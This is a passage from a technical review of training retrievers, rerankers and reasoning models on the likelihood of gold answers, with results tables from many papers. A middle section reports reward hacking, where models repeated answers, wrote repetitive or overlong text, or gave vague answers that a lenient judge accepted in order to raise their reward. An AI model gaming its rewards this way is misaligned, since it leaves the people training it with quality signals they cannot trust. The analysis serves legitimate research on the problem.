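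Izacard and colleagues concluded that pre-training mostly benefits the language model, which learns to use and combine information from the retrieved documents. They found no consistent difference between the objectives, and chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than EMDR² or attention distillation and needed less computation than leave-one-out.

Training the retriever mattered more during fine-tuning. Freezing it then lowered the 1,024-example average from 51.7 to 48.3, and accuracy on Natural Questions from 47.0% to 38.0%. The "fixed" retriever in the table scored 45.3% on Natural Questions, so it was probably fixed only during pre-training and then trained on the task examples like the others. That would help explain why the rows are so close.

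Joint training also requires recomputing the stored vectors for all the documents, because they go out of date each time the retriever changes. Izacard and colleagues estimate that doing this every 1,000 steps for 37 million Wikipedia passages adds about 30% to the computation needed for training. Training only the part of the retriever that encodes questions avoids this, and with 64 examples it did slightly better than training the whole retriever (45.7 against 44.1).

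### A frozen scorer and a different generator

Atlas changes the language model's weights, which isn't possible with a model available only through a commercial service. Shi and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only the retriever. They scored documents with GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized OpenAI model, and trained on 800,000 text excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The first 128 tokens of each excerpt served as the question and the next 128 as the gold answer.

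The generator for question answering was Codex, a much larger OpenAI model. It read ten documents, each in its own prompt, and the system averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to documents the retriever scored higher. Scoring documents one at a time therefore suited this system better than it suits one whose generator reads all the documents together.

The table gives percentage accuracy. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

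| | No documents | Untrained retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from adding retrieved documents, even with an untrained retriever. Training the retriever contributed 0.8 of the 4.9 points (16%) on Natural Questions, and 11% to 14% of the improvement on the other two sets. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, retrieval reduced the bits needed to encode text from the Pile by 4.7% with the untrained retriever and 7.7% with the trained one, so training accounted for almost 40% of the reduction. Bits and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but training seems to have helped more with predicting text, the task the retriever was trained for, than with answering questions. Training with a scorer other than Codex may also have reduced accuracy,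 but Shi and colleagues did not test this by training a retriever with Codex as the scorer.

### Training on the order alone

Another approach uses likelihood only to rank the documents, then trains the retriever on the ranking. *W-RAG* (Nian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retrieved 100 passages for each question with BM25 and ranked them by the average log-probability per token that Llama 3-8B assigned to the gold answer given each passage. The top passage became the positive example, which the retriever learned to rank above other passages. Because only the top passage is used, neither the temperature nor the choice between ratios and differences matters any longer.

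Training used 2,000 questions per dataset and testing used another 2,000, with Llama 3.1-8B reading the top five passages. The table compares exact-match accuracy with recall, the share of human-marked evidence found in those five passages. All three rows start from the same retriever, and all figures are percentages.

| Training labels | Natural Questions: accuracy | Recall | SQuAD: accuracy | Recall | WebQuestions: accuracy | Recall |
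|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.75 | 39.52 | 30.10 | 15.97 | 20.89 | 13.70 |
| Likelihood | 42.00 | 42.67 | 34.95 | 20.01 | 23.63 | 18.80 |
| Human | 43.60 | 47.15 | 35.05 | 20.72 | 23.42 | 22.62 |

Training retrievers on likelihood labels raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.9 points. On SQuAD and WebQuestions, these retrievers did about as well as those trained on human labels, even though they found less of the marked evidence on WebQuestions. On MS MARCO, whose answers are longer, exact match fell slightly from 5.42% to 5.23%, but word overlap with the gold answer rose from 31.1 to 32.4, compared with 31.6 for human labels.

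W-RAG always labels one of the 100 passages as positive, even if none is useful. BM25's top 100 contained only about 80% of the marked evidence, so some labels must have been poor. The lower ranks also contain little information. In one example from Nian and colleagues, the likelihoods of the 50th and 51st passages differed by about 0.00003.

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, use the order of all the documents. They leave the retriever alone and train a reranker to reorder its top ten documents, five of which go to the generator. For each pair in which document *i* is more useful than document *j*, the loss for their neural reranker is

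$$\left(\frac{1}{r_i} - \frac{1}{r_j}\right)\log\left(1 + e^{s_j - s_i}\right),$$

where *r* is a document's rank by usefulness and *s* is the reranker's score. Confusing the first document with the tenth has a weight of 0.9, and confusing the ninth with the tenth has a weight of only 0.01.

Chandra and colleagues compared this loss with a KL loss modelled on REPLUG's, using the same neural reranker. They also tested a reranker made of decision trees, which needs less compute. BM25 retrieved the documents, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, supplied the usefulness scores for all three generators. The table gives percentage accuracy on Natural Questions.

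| Document order | Llama 3.2-1B | Phi-3 (3.8B) | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.76 | 26.76 | 35.48 |
| Neural reranker, KL loss | 29.32 | 28.95 | 37.75 |
| Decision trees, ranking loss | 28.91 | 28.22 | 37.12 |
| Neural reranker, ranking loss | 29.99 | 29.33 | 38.22 |

The ranking loss beat the KL loss by a small but statistically significant 0.4 to 0.7 points. Chandra and colleagues argue that the KL loss weights mistakes at the top and bottom of the list equally. Whether it does depends on the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the target on the top few documents, so a better choice of temperature might have narrowed the gap.

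Scores from Phi-3 helped the larger Qwen model as much as they helped Phi-3 itself. With the ranking loss, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Phi-3. But it isn't clear that these scores were likelihoods, because the paper's text defines usefulness by grading the generated answer, while the caption to its diagram refers to the model's probabilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the ranking loss than about likelihood as a score.

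### Correcting for what the model already knows

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, train a reranker, which they call a selector, to choose a single passage. Their score adjusts the probability of each answer token according to how much the passage changed it:

$$\tilde{p}(a_t \mid q, d) \propto p(a_t \mid q, d)\left(\frac{p(a_t \mid q, d)}{p(a_t \mid q)}\right)^{0.5}.$$

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier answer tokens. The score is the perplexity of the gold answer under the adjusted probabilities, so a lower score is better.

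This adjustment can change the order of the documents, unlike subtracting the same baseline from every document's score, because the program then rescales the probabilities of all possible tokens to sum to 1. A passage therefore loses some credit if it also makes a wrong answer much more likely. The next table shows this for the question of who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. The numbers are invented, each name counts as one token, and each passage changes the probabilities of all the other answers by the same factor.

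| | No passage | Passage naming both singers | Passage naming only Linda Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Davis (gold answer) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Trisha Yearwood | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| All other answers | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted probability of the gold answer | – | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Plain likelihood ranks the passage that names both singers higher, but with that passage greedy decoding outputs the wrong singer. The adjusted score ranks the other passage higher, which leads to the right answer as long as no other single answer has a probability above 0.30. The correction works less well if the wrong answer was already likely without the passage. Suppose a passage raises the gold answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers a rival from 0.60 to 0.50. The adjusted probabilities are 0.46 for the gold answer and 0.40 for the rival, but ordinary greedy decoding still outputs the rival.

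The selector's target is proportional to 1/(1 + *M*), where *M* is the adjusted perplexity. For one-token answers, this gives targets close to Atlas's. If the answer's adjusted probability is 0.8 with one document and 0.4 with another, the first document's target is 0.61, compared with 0.67 in Atlas.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues also had the language model write a background passage, so that the selector had an alternative when all the retrieved passages were unhelpful or harmful. In the table, Llama 3-8B answers from one passage, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the gold answer. The figures are percentages.

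| Passage chosen by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 38.14 | 31.80 | 23.40 | 35.04 |
| Reranker before training | 30.86 | 35.80 | 24.20 | 37.50 |
| Trained selector, retrieved passages only | 41.25 | 37.80 | 27.20 | 41.24 |
| Trained selector, with the model's own passage | 41.97 | 39.60 | 31.40 | 42.51 |

Training improved the reranker on all four datasets, most on Natural Questions, although the training questions came only from HotpotQA and WebQuestions. On some datasets, the selector placed an answer-bearing passage first less often than the retriever did, yet the generated answers were more accurate. On WebQuestions, the model did better with no passage (44.39%).

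The evidence for the adjustment itself is weak. Training on plain perplexity instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 points on 2WikiQA, but each test had 500 questions, so the differences are only seven and ten answers.

The passage with the highest likelihood score does not always lead to a correct answer. When preparing their training data, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues started with almost 24,000 questions and dropped those for which the top passage still led to a wrong answer. The paper gives the number that remained as about 10,000 in one place and 14,084 in another, so they dropped at least 40% of the questions. For some of these, perhaps none of the passages would have worked.

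### Likelihood, human labels and judgements of usefulness

In *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of training labels on about 491,000 MS MARCO questions with 31 passages each. The first came from human annotators and the second from gold-answer likelihood, following REPLUG. For the third, Qwen2.5-32B selected the relevant passages, wrote a pseudo-answer from them, and ranked the passages by how useful they were for producing that answer. The top 10%, about one passage per question, became positive examples.

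Some retrievers were trained on one kind of label and then on another. In the table, *MRR@10* is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The second column is the average NDCG@10 on 14 search tasks outside MS MARCO, and the last is the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B when given the top five passages.

| Training labels | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 14 other tasks, NDCG@10 | Natural Questions, accuracy (%) |
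|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 38.6 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Likelihood | 33.8 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| Usefulness ranking | 35.7 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Human, then likelihood | 34.5 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Likelihood, then 20% of human labels | 36.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| Likelihood, then all human labels | 38.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness ranking, then all human labels | 39.2 | 44.3 | 43.8 |

The retriever trained on likelihood did worst of the three on every measure. On Natural Questions, it was 4.3 points less accurate than the one trained on usefulness rankings. The retriever trained on human labels did best on MS MARCO itself, partly because human labels also define the relevant passages in that test. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the likelihood-trained retriever depended too heavily on the answers in its training data and so transferred poorly to other tasks.

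Likelihood training was more useful before training on human labels than after it. When it came after, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 42.8% to 39.2%, so the retriever lost some of what it had already learned. When it came first, followed by training on all the human labels, accuracy was 43.5%, slightly higher than with human labels alone.

The temperature may have put likelihood at a disadvantage. Zhang, Tang and colleagues set it to 1.0 throughout, whereas REPLUG used 0.1. Suppose the gold answer has a probability of 1 with one passage and 0 with each of the other 30. REPLUG's formula assigns the first passage a target of 99.9% at a temperature of 0.1, but only 8% at 1.0, with about 3% for each of the others. If their program applied the softmax to raw probabilities, as REPLUG's formula does, the retriever had very little to learn from. If it used log-probabilities, the target would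 be the same as Atlas's and this objection would not apply. The training losses also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

Usefulness rankings were also the cheapest labels to produce. Zhang, Tang and colleagues put their cost at $339 in computing time, compared with about $1.37 million for human labels at 9 cents per passage. They estimate $44,639 for likelihood labels, but nearly all of that is for writing the gold answers. If a dataset already has answers, likelihood labels cost $448 in computing time.

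## What happens to accuracy when a system is trained to raise the score?

Training a system to raise gold-answer likelihood usually makes it more accurate, but the likelihood can rise much further than the accuracy. Most retrievers trained this way lead to better answers than the models they started from. The best-documented losses in accuracy come from generators trained to make the gold answer likely after their own reasoning. Some of these gave the gold answer a far higher likelihood than generators trained on graded answers did, but their sampled answers were correct less often.

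### Overstatement and harm

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It covers two effects. *Overstatement* means that the highest-scoring document is less useful than its score suggests, because part of the score is usually luck. *Harm* means that raising the score lowers accuracy. Any imperfect score leads to overstatement, but harm occurs only if high scores systematically come from something that damages the answers.

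To see how large overstatement can be, let a document's score *S* be its true value *V* plus an error *ε*. Suppose that *V* and *ε* are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. Documents with a score of *s* then have an average true value of

$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The highest-scoring of 100 candidates therefore has, on average, only half the advantage its score suggests. The table gives averages in standard deviations of the true value, where an average document is zero. In the last column, one document in 100 is a decoy, which always gets the highest score but is no more useful than an average document.

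| Number of candidates | Score of the top document | Its true value | Its true value with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

A longer list always leads to a better choice when there are no decoys, even though half of the apparent advantage is error. If there are decoys, the choice gets worse as the list grows, because the chance that the list contains one rises from 10% for a list of 10 to 63% for a list of 100.

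In one test, Llama 3 8B answered far more accurately when it read the document with the highest gold-answer likelihood out of 100 than when it read the retriever's top-ranked document. If some documents score high without helping the model answer correctly, they were too rare in that experiment to outweigh the benefit.

A retriever doesn't see the gold answer when it ranks documents for a new question, so it can learn only the errors in the score that follow a pattern in the question and the document. Random errors differ from one training question to the next and mostly cancel out. Training should therefore pick up the systematic errors, which are also the ones that can do harm. Reinforcement learning researchers call exploiting such errors *reward hacking*. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines it as a mismatch between the reward used for training and the true reward, which is often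 unavailable.

### Possible causes of harm in retrieval

One possible cause of a gap between likelihood and accuracy is a passage that contains the answer text without supporting it. For the question of when *The Magic Flute* premiered, a passage on Mozart's death in 1791 may raise the probability of "1791", and may also raise accuracy, since the generator can copy the year. A retriever cannot search for the answer text, but it could learn to prefer passages that list many dates or names. Such passages would often make both the gold answer and competing answers more likely. This is a prediction, and the evidence from trained retrievers is indirect.

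That evidence is also mixed. On some datasets, the selector that Jiang, Zhao and colleagues trained on likelihood made answers more accurate but ranked passages containing the answer first less often, the opposite of what a preference for answer strings would produce. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suspected that their likelihood-trained retriever depended too heavily on the answers in its training data. They also observed that accuracy fell when they trained on likelihood after training on human labels, but their choice of temperature may explain the drop.

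Outside retrieval, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a generator when an evaluator model judged its solutions to be correct. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, partly because the generator repeated its final answer excessively. Adding gold answers to the evaluator's prompt for as few as 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. The reward was the evaluator's judgement, not the probability of a gold answer, so gold-answer likelihood may not have the same weakness.

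*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them. The rewriter could be rewarded for simply including the answer in the question. To discourage this, the paper computes the perplexity of the correct answer before and after rewriting, and penalizes a large drop as a sign of a leak. In retrieval, the same drop would count as evidence that a document is useful.

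Another possible cause is that training exploits quirks of one scorer, such as giving higher scores to a certain format. Some evidence suggests this effect is small. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses gold-answer probability to reward models for gathering evidence from long texts. It replaced its Qwen3-4B scorer with Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that the method is not very sensitive to the choice. But both scorers are Qwen models, so the test would miss any quirk they share. Rerankers trained on one model's scores have also helped generators from other families, which would not happen if the rerankers had mainly learned that model's quirks.

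### Utility-Aligned Embeddings

Sandhu and colleagues report both a likelihood-based measure and the quality of the written answers for their retriever, Utility-Aligned Embeddings (UAE), which makes it possible to compare the two. They train it in three steps:

1. Llama 3 8B, which is also the generator, scores each document by the per-token average probability of the gold answer.
2. A small *reward model* learns to predict which of two documents has the higher score. Its loss is zero once the better document leads by at least a fixed amount *δ*.
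3. A softmax turns the reward model's scores into target probabilities, and the retriever learns to match them by minimizing the KL divergence. The training set includes documents that resemble the question but that the reward model scores well below the gold evidence.

The retriever is therefore trained to match a reward model, which is trained to match the likelihood. On validation questions from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the reward model ordered 70% of document pairs correctly. Some of the retriever's errors may therefore come from the reward model rather than from the likelihood.

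In the table, utility is the average likelihood-based score of the top-ranked document, and F1 measures the word overlap between the generated answer and the gold answer. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers. UAE started from BGE-Base. ColBERTv2 is a retriever that compares the question and the document token by token.

| Method | QASPER: utility | F1 | NewsQA: utility | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
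| BGE-Base | 0.82 | 23.9 | 4.74 | 38.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.98 | 26.7 | 5.50 | 47.3 |
| BGE reranker | 1.09 | 27.4 | 5.73 | 46.5 |
| UAE | 1.33 | 27.0 | 5.82 | 45.6 |
| UAE, then BGE reranker | 1.15 | 28.5 | 5.87 | 49.8 |
| UAE, then language-model reranker | 1.26 | 29.8 | 5.74 | 49.8 |

Many of these utilities are above 1, but the printed formula is an average of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The paper doesn't explain the scale. The figures can still rank the methods, but they don't show how much more probable the gold answer became.

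On NewsQA, UAE has a higher utility than ColBERTv2 but a lower F1. UAE beats its starting model on both measures and both question sets, so training on the score improved F1, though the score overstated the benefit. The paper's abstract gives the relative gain in F1 on QASPER as 17.3%, but F1 rose from 23.9 to 27.0, which is a gain of 13%.

Utility and F1 rank methods fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on NewsQA and 0.78 on QASPER across the 13 methods that don't combine UAE with a reranker. UAE ranks second by utility on both sets, but fourth by F1 on NewsQA and sixth on QASPER. A system trained to raise one measure would be expected to rank higher on that measure than on others. Atlas shows a similar gap, since all its retriever objectives lowered the loss but most didn't improve accuracy with 1,024 examples.

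The last two rows show larger departures. Adding a language-model reranker to UAE lowered utility on both question sets but raised F1 by 2.8 and 4.2 points. Utility covers only the top document, so if the generator read several, the F1 gain may have come from the others.

The comparison with BGE-Base probably overstates UAE's advantage. BGE-Base and UAE's reward model each chose some of the 50 candidate documents for each question, so the list included many documents that BGE-Base tends to rank too high. Even BM25, which only matches words, had a higher F1 than BGE-Base on NewsQA (41.8 against 38.6). However, UAE's improvement doesn't seem limited to its training data, because a version trained only on QASPER did at least as well as BGE-Base on four other question sets.

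### Probability as a reward for reasoning

Researchers have also used gold-answer likelihood to train models to reason. A chain of reasoning takes the place of the document, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to the gold answer after that chain. In the usual alternative, the model writes a chain and an answer, a program or another model grades the answer, and training reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. Grading by program works well in mathematics but poorly where answers can take many forms.

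VeriFree, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed, has the model write only the chain *z*. The program then appends the gold answer and computes its probability *R(z) = p(a\* | q, z)*. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = E_z\left[R(z)\left(\nabla \log p(z \mid q) + \nabla \log p(a^* \mid q, z)\right)\right].$$

The first term in the inner brackets makes the chain more probable, and the second makes the gold answer more probable after that chain. *R(z)* multiplies both, so a chain that makes the gold answer unlikely has little influence. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that wrongly concludes there are 7 apples when the answer is 6. Methods that give the second term a fixed weight still train the model to write "6" after that chain. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this could teach the model to ignore its own reasoning, but they don't test this directly.

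When only one wording of the answer is accepted, VeriFree's average gradient is the same as that from sampling answers and marking them by exact match. VeriFree's gradient is less noisy because it uses the exact probability of the gold answer instead of a mark of 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues also subtract from each chain's reward the average reward of the other chains for the same question. Without this step, final accuracy was more than three points lower.

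The training set contained about 61,000 questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a trained verifier model marked the answers. Accuracy and the average probability of the gold answer had a correlation of 0.82 during training. They showed no sign of diverging, although any two quantities that rise during training are usually correlated.

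*RLPR* replaces the probability of the whole answer with the mean of its token probabilities. It also subtracts the score without reasoning, sets negative results to zero, and drops questions for which all the reasoning chains get similar rewards. The subtraction alone would not change how chains for the same question compare, since they share a baseline, but setting negative results to zero gives every chain that is worse than no reasoning the same reward.

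The first change mattered most. Going back to the likelihood of the whole answer cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems. Leaving out either of the other changes lowered accuracy by less than three points. *RLPR* doesn't limit the length of the reference answers, and one improbable token in a long answer can bring the product of the token probabilities close to zero.

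### Conflicting comparisons with marked answers

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, address the problem of other wordings. Their method, CER, has the model write both a chain and an answer *a*. It then rewards the answer according to how likely the gold answer is after chains that could also have led to *a*:

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j p(a \mid q, z_j)\, p(a^* \mid q, z_j)}{\sum_j p(a \mid q, z_j)}.$$

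The sums run over the 16 chains sampled for the question. If the gold answer is "No", a full sentence with the same meaning gets credit because the same chains lead to both answers. Wrong answers can get credit too. In one example with a gold answer of 14, the answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 got almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues present this as partial credit for a close answer, but a grader would mark 13 wrong.

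The three papers disagree about whether likelihood rewards are better than marking. The table gives accuracies as percentages, and those in the last two rows are averages over several tests.

| Comparison | Marked answers | VeriFree | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 65.9 (verifier model) | 67.2 | – |
| *RLPR*, Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 52.6 (rules) | 49.4 | 53.6 (RLPR) |
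| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, six tests | 51.7 (rules) | 48.4 | 52.3 (CER) |

In each row, the paper's own method did best. The results conflict even on the same test. On MMLU-Pro with the Qwen3-8B base model, VeriFree was 1.3 points ahead of the verifier model in Zhou and colleagues' experiments but 1.9 points behind it in Xiao and colleagues'. With the 4-billion-parameter model, VeriFree was 0.5 points ahead in one set of experiments and 5.0 points behind in the other.

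Answer length is a likelier reason for the difference in results than the choice of grader. VeriFree works best with short answers, and Xiao and colleagues describe no limit on answer length. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, while Zhou and colleagues used greedy decoding. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the same method gets different results in papers that use different graders, but this explains little here because MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice.

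Combining likelihood with marking may be safer than using either alone. Averaging CER with a rule-based mark gave the highest average accuracy in all four of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points. When *RLPR* combined its reward with rule-based marks on mathematical training data, accuracy rose by four points on TheoremQA and fell by one on Minerva, another set of science problems. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also supplements right-or-wrong marks with the log-probability of the gold answer, since the marks alone give the same score to every chain that leads to a wrong answer.

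### A higher likelihood with lower accuracy

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models with several rewards and found the clearest observed drift under a gold-answer reward. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracies are percentages, and a lower perplexity means a higher likelihood for the gold answer.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the gold answer |
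|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Correct sampled answer | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |

Among the trained models, higher likelihood went with lower sampled accuracy. Rewarding log-probability reduced perplexity to 1.55, but when sampled at temperature 1, the resulting model was 11 points less accurate than the one rewarded for correct answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the gap was almost 13 points. Under greedy decoding, all the rewards worked about equally well. Every trained model was far more accurate than the original, so rewarding log-probability still improved accuracy, but by less than rewarding correct answers did when the models were sampled.

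Log-probability heavily penalizes a very low probability for the gold answer, so training on it teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. In an invented example, two models favour the same answer to each question, and that answer is right 60% of the time. On the other 40% of questions, one of ten alternatives is right.

| | Concentrated model | Spread-out model |
|---|---|---|
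| Probability of the favoured answer | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each alternative | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Greedy accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sampled accuracy | 59% | 38% |
| Mean log-probability of the gold answer | −2.77 | −1.59 |

The spread-out model has the better log-probability because it rarely gives the gold answer a tiny probability. Its sampled accuracy is lower because it often samples a different answer even when its most likely answer is right. A system that decodes greedily would lose no accuracy by using it.

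### Long answers and long reasoning

Long reference answers cause different problems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on mathematical proofs, where the probability of reproducing a whole proof is practically zero. With the VeriFree reward, perplexity stayed at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but the average reasoning chain shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Ordinary training on the reference proofs, with no reasoning, reached the same perplexity.

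Before training, shorter chains already tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability, which may explain why training favoured them. Forcing the chains to stay long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only likelihood on these tasks, so it isn't known whether the proofs the model wrote became better or worse.

*NOVER* (2025) rewards a model when the reference answer has low perplexity. In some training runs, the model's output collapsed to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the problem. In others, the model wrote overlong, garbled text. The paper attributes these failures to a mismatch between the model in training and the outdated copy that computed the reward. Updating the copy regularly helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure.

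The reward formula may also have contributed to the overlong text. As printed, it divides the average negative log-probability by 1 + log *n*, where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens. If that average is 1.0 per answer token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. The longer chain scores better even though the answer is no more likely. The full method adds a bonus for chains that are both shorter and better than others, and gives no reward to badly formatted output. The paper reports stable training for more than 200,000 steps with these changes.

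In another documented failure, the reward stops distinguishing good reasoning from bad. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the probability of the gold answer after reasoning chains of different lengths. As the chains grew longer, the rewards for chains ending in right and wrong answers became more similar. Their mathematical argument adds little to this observation, because it assumes that the differences specific to each chain vanish as chains lengthen, which is most of what they set out to explain.

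Similar rewards are a problem for training methods that rescale each question's rewards to a standard spread. Rewards of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 then have the same effect as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so small, meaningless differences can steer training. Kao and colleagues respond by training more often on questions where the model is less uncertain, and by penalizing longer chains when all the chains are long and their rewards are close.

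With Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy over seven tests to 58.0%, compared with 56.2% for RLPR, and generated far fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with RLPR. Kao and colleagues suggest that the preference for easier questions and shorter chains may have given the model too little practice on hard problems.

A model cannot raise the likelihood of a fixed gold answer by making the answer itself more predictable, since it has no control over that text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for the likelihood of the model's *own* response. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the rated quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses also became more than three times as long and highly repetitive, because repeated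 text is easy to predict. This problem could return if a system trains on pseudo-answers and the model that writes them is also being trained.

### Training on expected answer quality

Instead of raising the likelihood of one answer, training can raise the expected quality of whatever the system writes. Zamani and Bendersky (2024), in *Stochastic RAG*, do this for a retriever and generator together. For a question *q* with gold answer *a\**, the objective is

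$$\sum_{y} U(a^*, y)\; E_{D}\left[p(y \mid q, D)\right].$$

*U* is any measure of answer quality between 0 and 1, *y* is a possible answer, and *D* is a list of documents drawn according to the retriever's scores. If *U* is 1 for the exact gold answer and 0 for everything else, only the gold answer's term remains in the sum, and the objective equals the gold-answer likelihood averaged over lists of documents. The two differ only when *U* is above 0 for other answers. The objective also scores documents together, in the lists given to the generator, which most likelihood training does not do.

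The sum over all possible answers is too long to compute, so Zamani and Bendersky sum over a sample of ten answers instead. Every 10,000 training steps, they run the current system on the upcoming questions, collect its 100 most probable answers to each, and draw ten at random. They make sure the gold answer is among them.

Choosing documents also makes training difficult, because a small change in a retriever's scores usually leaves the top *k* documents unchanged and so gives no gradient. Zamani and Bendersky add random noise to each document's score and take the top *k*, which is equivalent to sampling documents without replacement. The generator reads these documents, but they compute the gradient as if a softmax had made the choice, so the gradient is approximate as well as random.

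They applied this training to FiD-Light, which was then the leading system on most of the tasks they tested. The table gives percentage scores for the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-Light | 51.1 | 29.2 | 63.7 | 84.5 |
| With expected quality | 53.0 | 31.1 | 64.7 | 84.8 |

An answer counts here only if the system also ranks the human-labelled evidence first, and training used the same rule to measure quality. The gains therefore combine better answers with better retrieval of labelled documents. The study doesn't compare expected-quality training with likelihood training, so it cannot show which is better for accuracy.

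The main drawback of training on sampled results is noise. Suppose a generator answers correctly 54% of the time with one document and 50% with another. If it writes one answer with each, only the better document produces a correct answer 27% of the time, only the worse one does 23% of the time, and the rest are ties. It would take about 1,250 answers per document for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Sandhu and colleagues give high reward variance as one reason for not using reinforcement learning to train UAE.

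Zamani and Bendersky avoid part of this noise by weighting each candidate answer by its probability instead of scoring a single sampled answer. The choice of documents is still random. Their results changed little when they varied the number of samples used to estimate the average over document lists. This suggests that the remaining noise was manageable, but they didn't measure the noise in the gradients.

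Expected quality is also only as good a training target as the judge that measures it. *NOVER* trained Qwen2.5-7B with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge of its written answers. The model learned to give rough ideas that the judge accepted, and its accuracy on a set of general reasoning questions fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. Accuracy reached 21.6% with a stricter judge and 36.6% with *NOVER*'s own reward, which is based on the likelihood of the reference answer.

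## How can the score be checked, and what can replace it?

The most direct check is to take pairs of documents for the same question where the deployed generator answers correctly with one and wrongly with the other. The gold answer should be more likely given the document that led to the correct answer. A score unrelated to usefulness would order about half of these pairs correctly. If gold-answer likelihood does little better, the safest replacement is to grade the answers the generator writes with each document. Other replacements need no gold answer, but some give high scores to documents that make the model confident in a wrong answer.

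### A procedure for checking the score

1. Draw a random sample of questions like those the system will receive, and set some of them aside as held-out questions.
2. Retrieve perhaps 20 candidate documents for each question and compute the gold-answer likelihood with each one.
3. Have the deployed generator answer each question once per document and once with no document, using its normal prompt and decoding settings.
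4. Grade the answers, and have a person check a sample of the grades.
5. Within each question, pair every document that led to a right answer with every document that led to a wrong one. Count how often the document with the right answer has the higher likelihood.
6. On the held-out questions, give the generator the top-ranked set of documents and compare its accuracy with that of the current system. Repeat this with a second generator.

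*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses the measure in step 5, which it calls *within-question discrimination*, to test whether a model's confidence separates its right and wrong responses to the same question. The measure rose almost steadily with the gap in confidence between the two responses being compared. Splitting document pairs by their gap in likelihood would likewise show how large the gap has to be to be informative.

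The number of pairs varies widely between questions. A question with ten right and ten wrong answers gives 100 pairs, while a question with one right and 19 wrong answers gives 19. Averaging within each question before averaging across questions stops a few questions with many pairs from dominating the result. Pairs from the same question also share documents, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole questions.

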